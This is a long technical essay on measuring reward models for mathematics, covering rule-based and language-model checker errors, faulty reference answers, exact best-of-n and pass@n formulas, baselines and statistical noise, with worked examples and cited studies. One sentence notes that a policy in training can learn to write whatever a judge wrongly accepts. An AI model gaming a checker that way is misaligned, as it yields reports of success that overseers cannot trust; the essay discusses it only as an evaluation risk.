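Wang and colleagues graded 997 responses with both a rule-based checker and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected one that the checker accepted. An author then examined 40 of the 127 without knowing which grader had given which verdict, and could decide 34 of them. Weighted to the full set, about 87 of the 127 disagreements came from errors by the rule-based checker or from faulty reference answers.

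In *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, Snopov and Magai (2026) checked 3,990 answers to research-level problems with SymPy, then sent the rejected ones to three judges, who accepted 747 of them by majority vote. In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on 6,720 answers by Qwen3-8B to olympiad physics problems, but with a single judge, which accepted 1,753 of the rejected answers.

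| Study | Material | Accepted by the rules | Restored afterwards | Implied false-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Competition problems and AIME | 168 | about 87 | 34% |
| Snopov and Magai | Research-level mathematics | about 1,564 | 747 | 32% |
| Chen and colleagues | Olympiad physics | 739 | 1,753 | 70% |

The last column is the number restored divided by the sum of the two columns before it, assuming that everything the rules accepted was correct. Wang and colleagues put their checker's errors at 8.7% of all graded responses, but most of those responses were wrong anyway. The checker rejected up to a third of the correct ones.

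All three figures are probably high for an ordinary benchmark. The 70% corresponds to the 29.65% recall that Chen and colleagues report, and it depends on a single judge and on physics answers full of units and constants. Even if a third of the restored answers were wrong, the rules would still have rejected 61% of the correct ones. The competition problems in the first row are biased for a different reason. Wang and colleagues kept only problems on which a Qwen model got no accepted answer in eight attempts, and such a filter also selects problems whose correct answers the checker cannot read.

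Labelling errors depend mostly on the form of the answer. On the AIME part of the same sample, where every answer is a whole number, the rules and the judge disagreed on 2 of 299 responses, so the rules missed at most 2 of 57 correct answers (3.5%). Using only problems with whole-number answers avoids most labelling errors, but the benchmark then no longer covers intervals, matrices or formulas.

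### Why judges err the other way

A rule checker accepts an answer only if it finds a match, so it rejects any answer written in a form its programmer did not foresee, such as one with unusual notation or a stray word. A judge reads the whole solution along with the reference and does not reject by default. A plausible argument can therefore lead it to mark a solution correct even if the solution never states a final answer.

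The cases that Wang and colleagues examined fit this explanation closely. The rule checker was wrong in 21 of the 22 cases where it rejected an answer because it could not parse it. The judge was wrong in 8 of the 9 cases where the solution contained no boxed answer. In all eight, the solution had stopped partway through and the judge had given credit for the reasoning. This suggests sending parsing failures to the judge and counting unfinished solutions as wrong.

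An earlier comparison by the same team used a weaker judge with 8 billion parameters. Of 400 responses, both graders accepted 217 and rejected 124. The judge accepted the remaining 59 and the rule checker rejected them, so the rule checker never accepted a response that the judge rejected. Wang and colleagues conclude that the rule checker's false-positive rate is below 0.75%, using the statistical rule that zero events in n trials puts the true rate below about 3/n. But only wrong answers can become false positives, and at most 183 of the 400 were wrong if the jointly accepted ones were right. The limit is then 3/183, or 1.6%, and it still depends on a lenient judge noticing the errors.

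Aggarwal and colleagues show that rules can accept wrong answers when the answers are complicated, such as equations, sets or matrices. For a test called Principia VerifyBench, they collected 200 cases where Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed: 100 where only Math-Verify accepted the answer and 100 where only o3 did. Two people labelled each case, and the test kept the 168 on which they agreed. They judged 93 of these answers wrong. o3 was right in 94.05% of the 168 cases, which means it made ten errors, so Math-Verify must have accepted at least 83 of the wrong answers. Because the sample contains only disagreements, chosen equally from each direction, it can't show how common such errors are, and o3's 94% is not its accuracy on ordinary answers.

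Estimated error rates vary even more for language-model judges than for rule checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH500, a rule checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model judge had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. In the sample of 997, GPT-5.5 accepted about 40 incorrect responses, roughly 5% of all the incorrect ones.

Yan and colleagues built VerifyBench to measure this directly. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and at least two people labelled every solution. GPT-4o-mini was right 92.85% of the time. Math-Verify scored 83.6% on numbers and 72.0% on expressions. A harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, contains 1,000 solutions on which five strong judges had split three to two. The best judge on this set, GPT-4o, scored 72.6%, only slightly above the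 70.9% that a program would score by rejecting everything, since 709 of the 1,000 solutions are wrong. On the numbers and expressions in the hard set, Math-Verify was more accurate than every judge.

Using several judges helps less than their number suggests. The three judges in Snopov and Magai's study were unanimous 97.2% of the time, but similar models can all make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

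Checkers are not always too lenient. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker errs toward leniency or strictness depends on what it tests and who built it. In their example, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, used as a checker, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* recommends using rules where they have both high precision and high recall, and combining rules with a model elsewhere. That seems right for benchmark labels. Training carries a further risk, because a policy can learn to write whatever a judge wrongly accepts.

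### What label errors do to a score

Let a be the true accuracy of a reward model's selections, f the share of its correct selections that the checker marks wrong, and g the share of its wrong selections that the checker marks correct. The accuracy that the tester observes is

observed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g.

If a is 0.80, f is 0.10 and g is 0, the observed accuracy is 0.72, which is eight points below a even though the reward model made no extra mistakes.

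If f and g are the same for every reward model, the ranking stays the same, but the gaps between models are multiplied by 1 − f − g. With the MATH500 judge's rates of 16.2% and 33.6%, this factor is 0.50. A true difference of four points between two reward models then appears as two points, which a small benchmark cannot detect.

Comparisons between reward models can mislead when f and g differ from one model to another. This can happen because reward models select different solutions, and a checker may label some kinds less accurately than others. Suppose X often selects solutions that end in unusual notation, while Y tends to select solutions with boxed answers and long, fluent solutions, whose errors a judge often misses. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

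| Checker | Reward model | True accuracy | f | g | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | X | 80% | 15% | 0% | 68.0% |
| Rules | Y | 76% | 5% | 0% | 72.2% |
| Judge | X | 80% | 5% | 5% | 77.0% |
| Judge | Y | 76% | 5% | 30% | 79.4% |

X is the better reward model, but Y ranks higher under both checkers. Replacing the rules with a judge doesn't help here, because it swaps one bias in Y's favour for another. A reward model trained on labels from the same checker that marks the benchmark could gain in the same way, because it learned to give low scores to the notations that the checker rejects.

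The effect of checker errors on a ranking also depends on how they are distributed across problems. If a checker can't read any correct answer to a problem, every reward model gets that problem wrong, and the ranking hardly changes. Errors disturb the ranking when they affect only some of the correct solutions to a problem. Real errors seem to be a mixture of both kinds. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight attempts at the same problem, though part of it may only reflect how hard the problem is.

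### Correct solutions among the "incorrect" ones

For a list test, the tester needs solutions that are certainly wrong, and checker false negatives contaminate the supply. If a policy's pass rate is p and the checker has no false positives, the share of rejected solutions that are really correct is

pf / (pf + 1 − p).

If f is 10%, the share of "errors" that are actually correct solutions in an awkward format would be 1.1% for a problem with a pass rate of 10%, 9.1% at a pass rate of 50%, and 47% at a pass rate of 90%.

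A large share of rejected responses can be correct even when the checker misses few correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct, mostly because of differences in language, formatting or notation. A checker that misses 10% of correct answers would produce that figure if 86% of all responses were correct. If only half were correct, it would have to miss 63%. We therefore can't calculate f from the 38.5% without also knowing the pass rate.

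Each list in RewardMATH has one solution labelled correct and nine labelled incorrect. If each of the nine has an independent 5% chance of being correct, then 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%, of lists are expected to contain at least one mislabelled correct solution. A perfect reward model scores every correct solution above every wrong one, but it need not score the labelled correct solution above a mislabelled one. If it orders the correct solutions at random, it passes half of the lists with one mislabelled correct solution and a third of those with two, and its expected score is about 80%. The same 5% chance would lower its expected score by about 7 points with three solutions labelled incorrect per list, and by 2.5 points with one.

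Contamination can exceed 5%. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Zhu and Kang collected a model's supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were correct, because the reference was incomplete or the equivalence check had failed. At that rate, 80% of ten-solution lists would contain a correct solution mislabelled as wrong, and a perfect reward model would score about 51%. It is therefore worth checking every candidate labelled incorrect by hand, as Malik and colleagues did for RewardBench 2.

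### Wrong reference answers

Even a perfect checker gives wrong labels if the reference answer is wrong. It marks every correct solution to that problem as wrong, and marks any solution that gives the same wrong answer as the reference as correct. A reward model then gets credit on that problem only if it prefers an incorrect solution.

Wang and colleagues found ten defective references in their set of 354 problems. One problem asks for a largest palindrome, a number that reads the same in both directions. Its reference is 4884, but the correct answer is 49894, which is 101 × 494. Another reference lists only one of two solutions. Several contain damaged text, including one that breaks off after an equals sign. The defect rate is at least 2.8%, because the team checked only the problems that its audits happened to reach.

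Problems with defective reference answers, or with correct answers that the checker rejects, are easily mistaken for hard ones. Two authors had independently classified 18 problems as real failures to combine known steps. When the team reread the raw solutions, they found that 5 of the 18 had defective references. On several others, the answer was right but in a form the checker did not accept, such as a value where the reference had a multiple-choice letter. A second model, given the intermediate results, solved 16 of the 18 at least once in eight attempts. A benchmark that selects difficult problems by choosing those with few accepted solutions will also include problems with these labelling errors.

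Gupta and Joshi also list PRM800K under wrong references, with error rates of about 20%. Its labels apply to single steps, so the figure concerns process reward models and doesn't mean that a fifth of the final answers in MATH are wrong.

An easy way to find suspect reference answers is to look for problems where several strong policies give the same answer, which differs from the reference. Someone then has to solve each problem, since the policies may share a mistake.

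### Majority vote needs a checker too

Majority vote, the usual baseline for a reward model, depends more heavily on equivalence checking than the reward model does. The tester compares one answer with the reference to mark a selected solution, but has to decide which of the n answers are the same to find the most common one.

Suppose eight attempts at a problem end in 1/2, 1/2, 0.5, 0.5, 50%, 2, 2 and 2. The first five are equivalent and correct. If the program counts votes by exact string, 2 wins with three votes. The majority-vote baseline is then marked wrong on a problem it should get right, and the reward model's advantage over the baseline looks larger than it is.

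Aggarwal and colleagues used majority vote to produce reference answers for new problems. They had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write eight answers to each problem and then judge whether each of the 28 pairs of answers matched. These verdicts could contradict each other. For example, the model might judge the first answer equal to the second and the second equal to the third, but the first different from the third. To fix this, they tested each verdict against the other answers, overturned verdicts that fitted too few of them, and then joined the answers into groups. They took a reference answer only from a group that contained at least five of the eight answers. This method removes many doubtful problems, but an error shared by at least five answers still becomes the reference answer.

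Chen and colleagues point out that when an answer has several parts, a vote on only the last box ignores the rest, so they vote on all the boxes together, in order. For a baseline in a reward-model benchmark, it is safest to group the answers with the same checker that labels the solutions, and to inspect by hand the problems where the winning group is small.

### Errors in the labels that train a reward model

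Developers use the same kinds of checker to label the solutions they train reward models on. A false negative in these labels trains the reward model to give a correct solution a low score. If the checker always rejects a certain notation, the reward model can learn to give lower scores to solutions that use it.

*AceMath* tried to keep mislabelled solutions out of its training data with a method called score-sorted sampling. For 350,000 problems, it used GPT-4o-mini's answers as references and collected four solutions from each of 14 language models. A rule-based toolkit labelled the solutions correct or incorrect, and an existing reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, ranked each group separately. *AceMath* then drew six training examples per problem from the 14 highest-scored correct solutions and the 14 lowest-scored incorrect ones. A good reward model will usually give a correct solution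 a high score even if it was labelled incorrect, so the solution ends up near the top of the incorrect group and is left out of the training data.

The developers' 7-billion-parameter reward model had an average best-of-8 accuracy of 67.07% on seven problem sets with random sampling and 67.41% with score-sorted sampling, a gain of 0.34 points. They averaged over 100 random draws of candidates, which reduces the noise in a given reward model's score but doesn't measure how much the score would change if they trained the model again. The gain is in the expected direction but too small to be strong evidence that score-sorted sampling is better.

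The method's gains might be limited for three reasons. It discards convincing wrong solutions along with mislabelled correct ones, and convincing errors are the most useful training examples for a reward model. It also passes on the older reward model's systematic errors. And if the test labels come from similar rules, a reward model that has learned to accept correct answers in unusual notation won't score higher for it. Sending the high-scored "incorrect" solutions to a judge or a person, instead of dropping them, would keep the useful errors, at some cost.

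More accurate labels can also improve a policy trained on them. Yan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 64 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH training problem and kept those that a judge model marked correct. Training on the solutions kept with Qwen3-4B as the judge, which scores 92.0% on VerifyBench, gave better results on three test sets than training on those kept with Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 73.05%.

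### How to audit a sample of labels

The first check needs only the benchmark's reference answers, not solutions. Following Xin's method, the tester rewrites these answers by adding a full stop at the end, replacing a fraction with a decimal, replacing an inequality with an interval, or reordering a set. The checker should accept every rewrite. The tester then makes each answer wrong, for example by adding 1, and the checker should reject it. The tester records crashes and timeouts separately. This check runs on an ordinary computer and catches the faults that are easiest to fix.

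The second check is a hand-marked sample of real solutions. The tester can only sample by the checker's label, but f and g are shares of the truly correct and truly wrong solutions, so the results need converting. Suppose the checker accepted 6,000 solutions and rejected 4,000. A person marks 200 from each group and finds 1 wrong solution among the accepted ones and 20 correct solutions among the rejected ones. Scaled up to the full pool, that is 30 false positives and 400 false negatives. The pool then has 5,970 + 400 = 6,370 correct solutions and 3,630 wrong ones, so f is 400/6,370, or 6.3%, and g is 30/3,630, or 0.8%. The estimate of g is very rough because the sample contained only one false positive.

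The person marking the solutions should not see the checker's label, and should confirm the reference answer before using it. It helps to sample rejected solutions by the reason for rejection, because parsing failures, missing answers and plain mismatches have very different error rates. Auditing only the cases where two checkers disagree takes less work, but it misses every error they share.

Because f and g can differ between reward models, the tester can't judge whether a ranking is safe from these overall rates and has to read the solutions that each reward model selected. If two reward models are close, the most informative problems are those where one selection is labelled "right" and the other "wrong". A 500-problem benchmark may have only 40 of these, which makes 80 solutions to read. The tester should also sample some problems where both selections have the same label, because one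 of those labels may be wrong and hide a real difference.

The tester should publish the checker's name, version and extraction settings with the results. Two settings of Math-Verify produced opposite labels for half of Xin's rewrites, so others can't reproduce the labels from the checker's name alone.

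## Computing best-of-n accuracy and the baselines it needs

Once every solution in a pool has a label and a score, a tester can calculate best-of-n accuracy exactly, without simulating any selections. The result is hard to interpret alone, because an accuracy of 63% can come from a reward model that improves on a random pick or from one that does worse than a majority vote. The tester also needs the pass rate, majority-vote accuracy and pass@n from the same pool, and an estimate of how much best-of-n accuracy depends on the choice of problems.

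*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) defines V(n) for a single problem as the probability that the highest-scored of n independent solutions is correct, with ties broken at random. Best-of-n accuracy is the average of V(n) over all problems. With n = 1 there is nothing to choose from, so V(1) is the problem's pass rate.

### The exact formula

The obvious way to estimate V(n) is to draw n solutions from the pool at random, check whether the top-scored one is correct, and repeat. A formula gives the average over every possible draw. Sort the K solutions in a pool from lowest score to highest, and let r_(j) be 1 if the solution in position j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Then

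V(n) = Σ_j C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n) · r_(j),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. There are C(K, n) possible samples. The solution in position j wins a sample when it is in the sample and the other n − 1 solutions all come from the j − 1 below it, which can happen in C(j − 1, n − 1) ways.

For example, a pool of four solutions might have labels 0, 1, 1, 0 in ascending order of score. For n = 2 there are six possible pairs, and best-of-n selects the four solutions in 0, 1, 2 and 3 of them, respectively. The second and third solutions are correct, so V(2) is (1 + 2)/6 = 0.50. For n = 3 there are four possible samples. Best-of-n selects the top solution, which is wrong, in three of them and the one below it, which is correct, in the fourth, so V(3) is 0.25. For n = 4 it always selects the top solution, so V(4) is 0. Accuracy falls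 as n grows because larger samples are more likely to include the wrong solution that the reward model scores highest.

When solutions have tied scores, the tester replaces each of their labels with the tied group's average, which gives the expected result of breaking ties at random. If the top two solutions in the example had equal scores, the labels would become 0, 1, 0.5, 0.5, and V(4) would be 0.5 instead of 0. Skipping this step can bias a benchmark badly, because many programs return the first of several equal maxima. If the file lists correct solutions first, a judge that gives every solution the same score will then appear perfect.

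The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many pools equals the true V(n). *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) explains that if the K solutions are independent attempts, any n of them are distributed exactly like n fresh attempts. The weights also take almost no computation. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) cancels their large factors to avoid numerical problems with big pools. The top solution's weight is n/K, and each weight below it is the previous one multiplied by (j − n)/(j − 1), where j is the position of the solution just above, counted from the bottom.

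With 64 solutions and n = 8, the top solution has a weight of 12.5% and the top eight together have 68%, so the order of the bottom half of the pool hardly matters. Gui and colleagues point out that best-of-n accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. One pool gives V(n) for every n up to K but no information about larger samples, and Gui and colleagues warn against extending a rising curve past the size of the pool.

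The values r_(j) don't have to be 0 or 1. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025), on reward models for images and text, averages over all subsets of 64 responses in the same way but uses marks from GPT-4o instead of labels. Whatever values are used, they must be separate from the scores used for selection. If r_(j) were the reward model's own scores, the curve could never fall, because the highest score in a larger sample is on average at least as high. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study a subtler form of this problem, in which a judge scores each candidate several times. The winner's scores are high partly by luck, so reusing them overstates its quality. They instead select with all but one of the scores and evaluate with the one left out. Labels from reference answers avoid the problem, but labels from a judge that is also the reward model do not.

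### Pass@n and majority vote from the same pool

If c of the K solutions are correct, the matching estimate of pass@n is

1 − C(K − c, n) / C(K, n).

The fraction is the share of samples that contain no correct solution. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces the formula to the paper on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, and names two conditions for using it: the attempts must be independent, and the pool should be large compared with n.

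*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses simulations to show that putting the observed pass rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a biased estimate of pass@n. If the true pass rate is 50%, pass@2 is 75%. Over many pools of four solutions, the biased estimate averages 69%, while the exact formula averages 75%. Drawing samples from the pool with replacement, so that the same solution can appear twice, causes the same error.

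The second condition matters most when n equals K, because the pool then contains only one sample of size n. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) shows how unreliable a single sample can be. The researchers drew 128 answers to each problem and kept only the problems with no correct answer, so pass@128 was zero. When they drew 128 fresh answers to each remaining problem, the same method solved about 19% of them. The researchers had kept some problems that the method could solve but had missed by chance, along with those it could not solve.

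Majority vote has no equally simple formula, because the result depends on both the number of wrong answers and how they are distributed. Testers usually estimate it from random draws. In the pool of four, for example, the result can depend on whether the two wrong solutions end in different answers or share one.

| n | Best-of-n | Majority vote, wrong answers differ | Majority vote, wrong answers agree | Pass@n |
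|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

At n = 2, majority vote is no better than a single attempt for any pool of answers, because the two answers either agree or tie, and a tie is broken at random. Comparing a reward model with majority vote is therefore informative only when n is at least 3.

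The comparison matters because a vote takes very little computation. A developer who already has n solutions can count how often each answer appears on an ordinary computer, whereas a reward model with 72 billion parameters has to process every solution. A reward model that does no better than the vote adds computation but no accuracy, at least on problems whose answers a program can compare.

The pass rate is a lower baseline, but some reward models still score below it. In Gan and colleagues' best-of-n results on solutions by a Qwen3 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a process reward model trained only on step labels averaged 46.0%, below the 51.6% pass rate expected from picking at random.

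Such a failure is easy to miss without the pass rate. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward model that checks a solution over several turns and can run Python code. The paper's best-of-n table covers 17 reward models and judges but omits the pass rate, majority vote and pass@n. On MATH500, the table lists the process reward model EurusPRM-Stage2 at 36.0% for n = 32, which looks weak but not absurd. Another experiment in the paper, in which a policy revised its first attempts using feedback, allows a rough estimate of the pass rate. Subtracting the reported gains from the final accuracy and adding back the losses gives a starting accuracy of 47.0% for five of the six models tested and 43.2% for the sixth. Both figures are above 36.0%, so EurusPRM-Stage2 was choosing worse than chance.

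### AceMath-RewardBench and the headroom share

*AceMath* includes a benchmark, AceMath-RewardBench, that reports both a voting baseline and a ceiling. It covers seven problem sets: GSM8K, MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math (undergraduate science and mathematics), the English version of the 2023 Chinese college-entrance exam, College Math, and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Eight models, ranging from Mathstral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen2.5-Math 72B, each wrote eight solutions to every problem, for a total of 64 per problem. For each problem, the testers drew eight of the 64 solutions at random and recorded whether the one the reward model scored highest was correct. They averaged the results over 100 seeds.

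The exact formula would have covered all 4.4 billion possible draws of eight solutions from each pool. The 100 seeds come close enough, with a random error of at most about 0.2 points on a set of 500 problems. A sample of eight contains, on average, one solution from each of the eight models, so the scores measure selection from a mixed group of policies rather than from any one policy a developer might use.

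These are the 2024 averages over the seven sets. The last column is the headroom share, which is the part of the gap between majority vote and pass@8 that the reward model closes:

headroom share = (best-of-n − majority vote) / (pass@n − majority vote).

| Selector | Average accuracy (%) | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@8 | 77.21 | 100% |
| AceMath-72B-RM | 69.53 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.46 | 29% |
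| AceMath-7B-RM | 67.41 | 20% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 66.24 | 11% |
| Majority vote | 64.95 | 0% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 62.84 | −17% |
| Internlm2-20b-reward | 61.32 | −30% |

AceMath-72B-RM and Skywork-Reward-Gemma are less than seven points apart in accuracy, but majority voting scores between them. AceMath-72B-RM closes over a third of the gap, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma gives worse results than using no reward model. Accuracy alone could make Skywork-Reward-Gemma look only slightly weaker than AceMath-72B-RM. All four general-purpose reward models in the comparison scored below majority voting, including the Skywork models, although half of the Skywork training data was mathematics.

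A low raw score can also hide a large improvement. When AceMath-72B-RM chose among eight solutions by AceMath's 1.5-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was 69.4%, 9.4 points higher than for a single attempt by that policy. With the 72-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was 74.8%, but the improvement was only 3.0 points because that policy's single attempts were already more accurate and left less room for improvement.

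The headroom share makes such results easier to compare, but it is unstable when the gap between the baseline and pass@n is small. On GSM8K, majority vote scores 96.22% and pass@8 scores 98.86%, a difference of about 35 problems out of 1,319. Getting four more or four fewer problems right would change a reward model's share by 11 percentage points. The share also depends on n and on the baseline, so a share measured from the pass rate can't be compared with one measured from the majority vote.

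The benchmark gives each of its seven sets equal weight regardless of size, so each of Minerva Math's 272 problems counts almost five times as much as a GSM8K problem.

### When pass@n is a false ceiling

Pass@n gives credit for a right final answer however the policy arrived at it. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of eight guesses is right with probability 1 − 0.75^8, or 90%. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions in law, uses the same arithmetic. It showed a model the four options eight times without the question, and expected no right answers on only 10.0% of sound items.

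This affects the MMLU part of AceMath-RewardBench, where pass@8 is 96.15%. A policy that knew the answers to 62% of the questions and guessed blindly on the rest would also reach 96%, with a single-attempt accuracy of 71%. Real policies don't guess blindly, because some wrong options attract them more than others, so luck probably contributes less than in this example. Even so, pass@8 is not a reliable measure of how many of these questions the policies could work out.

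The reward model can still gain from lucky guesses if it can identify the correct answer. AceMath-72B-RM raised accuracy on MMLU from 78.21% for the vote to 87.01%, its largest gain on any of the seven sets, and *AceMath* notes that larger reward models helped most on questions that need college-level knowledge. A reward model that only checks the reasoning would have little basis for selecting lucky guesses, since a correct guess looks much like a wrong one. Leaving out MMLU lowers the headroom share of AceMath-72B-RM from 37% to 34%, of Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B from 29% to 27%, and of Skywork-Reward-Gemma from −17% to −22%. The order stays the same, so the false ceiling has little effect on this comparison.

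Guessing is a minor problem when the answers are open-ended. On AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, eight blind guesses would succeed less than 1% of the time. But label errors have a similar effect. Suppose the answer checker accepts 1% of wrong solutions, independently of one another. On a problem that the policy can't solve, pass@8 is then 8% and pass@128 is 72%. Best-of-n accuracy doesn't accumulate these errors unless the reward model favours the solutions that the checker wrongly accepts, because the checker marks only one selected solution per problem. As n grows, the apparent gap between a reward model and a perfect selector can therefore widen even if the quality of the reward model's choices doesn't change.

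### The error from having few problems

Benchmarks use a limited number of problems, and a different set of the same kind would give a different score. If a tester records one right or wrong selection per problem, the standard error of an accuracy a on M problems is

√(a(1 − a) / M).

An accuracy of 50% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 has a standard error of 9.1 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. An accuracy of 86% on the 500 problems of MATH500 has a standard error of 1.6 points.

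The AIME 2024 results in *AgentV-RL* show how small the differences on such a set can be. The table converts some of the reported percentages into problems solved out of 30.

| Reward model | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic-Verifier-Qwen3-4B (the paper's own) | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 13 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B as a judge | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| Skywork-PRM | 7 | 12 | 10 |

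Zhang, Fu and colleagues describe the first row's rise from 46.7% to 53.3% as steady improvement with n, and call every other model's result at n = 128 significantly lower. The rise is one problem at each step. The lead over the best competitor is two problems, and two equally good reward models would differ by two or more problems by chance at least half the time. The Skywork-PRM row, which gains five problems and then loses two, gives an idea of the noise.

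The MATH500 results are better evidence for the same claim. Accuracy with the paper's reward model rises from 73.8% at n = 32 to 79.0% at n = 128, a net gain of 26 problems. That gain is nearly twice the standard error of the difference, calculated as if the two scores were independent. Because both scores come from the same problems, the actual standard error should be smaller.

Nearly all the AIME results are exact multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that the researchers drew only one sample of n solutions per problem for each n. They had 128 solutions to every problem, so they could have used the exact formula to average over all possible samples of 32 or 64 and remove some of the noise without generating more solutions. The formula could not have helped at n = 128, because only one sample of that size exists.

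### Why more draws are not enough

Chance affects a best-of-n score in three ways. The score depends on which samples the tester draws from the pool, but using the exact formula removes this variation completely. It also depends on which solutions the policy happened to write for the pool, and a larger pool reduces that variation. Finally, it depends on which problems are in the benchmark, and only adding more problems reduces that variation.

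Suppose a reward model selects a correct solution 90% of the time on half of the problems and 10% of the time on the other half, so its average accuracy is 50%. With 30 problems and one sample per problem, the standard error is 9.1 points. Unlimited fresh samples per problem would only reduce it to 7.3 points, because another 30 problems might include more easy or more hard ones.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, divides the noise in a benchmark score into prediction noise, which averaging repeated runs can remove, and data noise, which comes from the choice of problems. Repeating an evaluation on the same problems reveals only prediction noise. The spread across those runs is usually much smaller than the uncertainty about how the model would score on other problems of the same kind.

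Two recent papers report measurements of this narrower kind for AIME 2024. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) collected 128 attempts at each problem and divided them into 16 sets of eight. Pass@8 averaged 56.5% across the sets, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. On AMC23, a set of 83 competition problems, the standard deviation was 1.8 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averaged 32 attempts per problem and repeated the evaluation with three seeds, and its AIME scores varied by 0.7 to 1.2 points. The second paper therefore treats differences of a point or less as noise. That threshold is reasonable for judging whether one model did better on these 30 problems, but too low for deciding which model is better at competition mathematics.

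The same applies to the 100 seeds of AceMath-RewardBench. They make the score reproducible, but every draw comes from the same pools for the same problems, so adding seeds would not reduce the second and third kinds of error.

### Comparing reward models on the same pools

Most comparisons of reward models need only a precise estimate of the difference between their scores, which can be much more certain than either score. If two reward models choose from the same solutions to the same problems, a hard problem lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference largely cancels out. If they had different problems, one could win by getting an easier set. Even with the same problems, one could win because the policy happened to write better solutions for it to choose from.

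Wang calculates how much paired comparison and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using two language models that each solve about half of them. If the scores are treated as independent, they must differ by at least 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. On MATH500, Wang found that data noise in the difference between two models was typically less than half the prediction noise, so averaging helps there too. These figures are for models that write their own answers. Reward models that choose from the same pool often select the same solution, so their results should be even more closely related.

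In a hypothetical comparison, two reward models, X and Y, each select one solution for each of 500 problems, and each is right about 86% of the time. They get the same result on 460 problems. On the other 40, only X is right on 24 and only Y on 16, so X leads by 8 problems, or 1.6 points. The standard error of the difference would be 2.2 points if the two models' scores were independent, but it is 1.3 points when calculated from the paired results. The lead is still not convincing, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 16 about a quarter of the time. A split of 27 to 13, a lead of 2.8 points, would be significant at the 5% level.

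With the exact formula, each problem gives a fraction for each reward model instead of a right or wrong result. The tester subtracts one model's fraction from the other's on each problem, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of problems to get the standard error. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives no error bars because they are hard to compute correctly for samples drawn without replacement from one pool, though it uses the same draws for every method so that the comparisons are paired. Treating each problem as a single observation avoids the difficulty caused by overlapping samples, provided the problems are independent.

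Readers can do none of this from a table of averages. AceMath-72B-RM leads Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B by 1.07 points on AceMath-RewardBench, but the paired error is unknown without results for each problem. As a rough check, AceMath-72B-RM is ahead on six of the seven problem sets. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that AceMath-72B-RM is better. A file with one line per problem and one column per reward model would let readers calculate the paired error, and it would be small enough to publish with any benchmark.

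### What an average over several n leaves out

Some papers combine the results for several values of n into one number. Gan and colleagues average over n = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128. On MATH500, across six policies, their own reward model scores 74.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM scores 74.1%.

An average like this can't show whether accuracy rises or falls with n. Two hypothetical reward models could both average 74.4%, one rising from 71% to 73%, 74%, 76% and 78% as n grows, and the other falling through the same values. A developer who samples eight solutions should choose the second, and one who samples 128 should choose the first. The average helps neither developer because it gives equal weight to every n, including those they will never use.

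Results at the five values of n are correlated because they all use the same 500 problems. If they also draw from the same pool, the larger samples overlap heavily with the smaller ones. Their average therefore has only slightly less random error than a single result.

Averaging over policies raises a similar problem. The 0.3-point lead of Gan and colleagues' reward model depends on one of the six policies, the distilled DeepSeek model, on whose solutions it is ahead by 2.3 points. Without that policy, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM leads by 0.1 points. For a developer whose policy is Qwen3 1.7B, the overall ranking is reversed, with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM at 79.9% and Gan and colleagues' model at 78.3%.

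## Choosing problems of the right difficulty

If the policy's n attempts at a problem are all correct or all wrong, every reward model gets the same result on that problem. The choice of problems therefore limits how far apart two reward models can score, and it can determine which ranks higher.

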